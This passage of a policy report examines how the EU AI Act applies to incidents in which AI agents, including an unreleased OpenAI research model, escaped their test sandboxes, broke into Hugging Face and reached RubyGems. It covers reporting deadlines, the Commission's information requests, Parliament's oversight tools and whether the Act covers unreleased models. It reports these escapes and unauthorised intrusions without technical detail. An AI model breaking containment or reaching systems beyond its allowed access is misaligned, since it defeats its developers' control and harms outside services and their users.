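The developer must update its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should cover the chain of events, the model's role, any root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. This is far more than the "short and plain statement" that California requires.

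According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has not committed to the code's deadlines and must show its compliance another way.

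If the Hugging Face break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it, five days after it linked the attack to its agents. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July, so its notice was on time. Anthropic found its cases by 24 July and published them on 30 July, one day after a five-day deadline would have expired, so its notice could have been on time or slightly late.

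A less famous incident is a better test of the reporting duty. In May, OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, though the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes the report as required by EU rules, but notes that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be. The Commission is not known to have decided whether this one qualified. A published decision would show developers roughly where the threshold lies.

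Like the American laws, the code does not cover near misses, so OpenAI would not have had to report the alert of 27 June.

### The requests of late August

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced the first use of the new powers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but at least some must have been made earlier.

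The Commission sent two sets of requests. One asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, the access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Some later reports merge the two, implying that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about safety. The Commission did not name the recipients of either set or publish the deadlines.

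In August, Virkkunen described the security questions as mainly about stopping people or AI from stealing a model. By 9 October, when she addressed the Act's scientific panel, she also included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). That addition was much closer to what legislators elsewhere were asking about. The European Commission had convened the panel of independent experts for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation under Article 92, but it is not known to have done so.

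On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Constantin wrote that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. He added that The Next Web had not verified the report. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round. Virkkunen had said then that some developers would receive no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, and both companies had been in talks with it since July.

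If the report is right, the AI Office, like Greg Casar, found the companies' voluntary answers inadequate. Casar could only write again, but the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one that carries a fine for not answering. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Commission can make a simple request or a demand by formal decision, and that it has not said which it sent to the two companies.

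By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It is not known to have since found a breach or imposed a fine, and the replies remain private. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the rules had already made developers give regulators information, but declined to say what it was (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Members of the European Parliament therefore have little more information than the public.

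### What members of the European Parliament can do

Any member can send the Commission a written question, and the Commission must reply. Parliament's rules set a target of three weeks for priority questions and six weeks for others. The Commission can share only what it knows, and the Act obliges it to protect trade secrets, source code and the purposes of its investigations. It could probably say whether it had asked OpenAI about the July restart without revealing OpenAI's answer.

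What appears to have been such an exchange followed revelations about Anthropic's Mythos. Virkkunen was asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the Union had the technical skill to enforce its rules. According to Agence Europe, she said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety and that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" once the new powers took effect. A legal right of access may not be enough. The New Indian Express reports that American export controls made the EU wait months to test Mythos, and that an EU official admitted it could happen again.

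The escapes prompted four members, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, to warn of "legislative gaps" after the Commission shelved a separate law on liability for harm caused by AI. They argued that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Regnier replied that the Commission could enforce the Act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market.

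In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Benifei also said that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations and recall dangerous models from the EU market. The two positions are compatible if the powers are strong for models on sale and doubtful for models still in testing. In either case, he wants the office to have more staff and political backing.

Parliament's committees can question Commission officials in public, and the two committees most involved in the Act have a joint working group that monitors how the Commission applies it. Committees can also invite developers to hearings but cannot compel them to attend. After Amazon repeatedly failed to attend sessions on working conditions in its warehouses, Parliament withdrew the company's lobbyists' access badges in February 2024. Losing badges inconveniences a company that lobbies in Brussels,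 but it does not give Parliament any of the company's documents.

The most formal option is a temporary committee of inquiry. A quarter of the members, 180 in a full chamber of 720, can request one, and Parliament then votes on whether to set it up. Under the EU treaties, such a committee examines alleged breaches or maladministration by public authorities in implementing EU law. It could investigate whether the AI Office mishandled the RubyGems case, but it could not make OpenAI itself the subject of the inquiry. It also cannot examine facts that are before a court.

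A committee of inquiry can request documents from EU institutions and national governments, which may refuse on grounds of secrecy or security. It can only invite a private company to appear. Parliament has sought the power to summon witnesses since 2012, but the Commission and the national governments must both agree, and they have not. When an inquiry into spyware invited the Israeli company NSO Group in 2022, its representatives attended and said that at least five EU countries had used its Pegasus software, but they declined to answer many other questions. A committee that invited OpenAI could expect a similar response.

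### Does the Act cover a model nobody can buy?

The Commission's powers would be of limited use against an incident like the one in July if the Act did not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the attack.

The argument against coverage starts with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model goes on the market when it is first made available commercially in the Union. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before that point. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a structural gap, because the models that escaped were in internal tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, points out that the Act is product legislation and says experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model that its developer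 is still testing.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to collect data. Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting, but OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside the sandbox, so their accidental escape does not fit the definition well.

A better argument for coverage comes from Recital 97, in the Act's introductory text. It says a developer's duties should not apply to its own model if the model is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties may apply to other internal models, as the Commission's 2025 guidelines conclude. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house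 is outside the Act. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out arguments on both sides and treats the question as open.

On this reading, much depends on the research model's purpose. If OpenAI used it to build or check a product sold in Europe, it might count as essential to that product. If it was only an experiment in making models persistent, the case would depend on its effect on people's rights, for example if the data copied from Hugging Face included Europeans' personal information. A court can use a recital to interpret the law, but not to create a duty that the articles exclude.

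The Commission takes the broadest view. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This makes sense for a model that eventually goes on sale, since a developer cannot leave all its safety work until release day, but is less convincing for a model that is never sold. Regnier's condition, a loss of control that affects the internal market, would justify applying the duties to such a model, but Article 2(8) contains no such test. The Act uses similar language to define systemic risk, but that definition does not determine which models the Act covers.

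| Model at the time of the incident | If the Act begins at release | On the Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, already on sale in July | Covered | Covered |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, still in testing in January | Not covered | Covered |
| OpenAI's research model, never for sale | Not covered | Covered if its loss of control affected the EU market |

About 5% of the attacking agents in the July incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This was fortunate for the Commission, which can ask how OpenAI tested and contained that model without settling the harder question of how the Act applies to unreleased models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. A test that used only unreleased models would show how serious that problem is.

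Even if the Act covers the research model, the Commission's strongest sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, would be of little use, because this model was never on the market and OpenAI had already deactivated it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has shut down one model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such limits would directly address the cause of an escape, provided the AI Office could check the developer's test environment.

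The EU's courts could decide which reading is correct, but probably only after the Commission penalises a developer and the developer appeals, which could take years. Parliament could also ask for an amendment that explicitly covers internal testing, but only the Commission can formally propose one, and Regnier calls the existing rules "fully fit for purpose".
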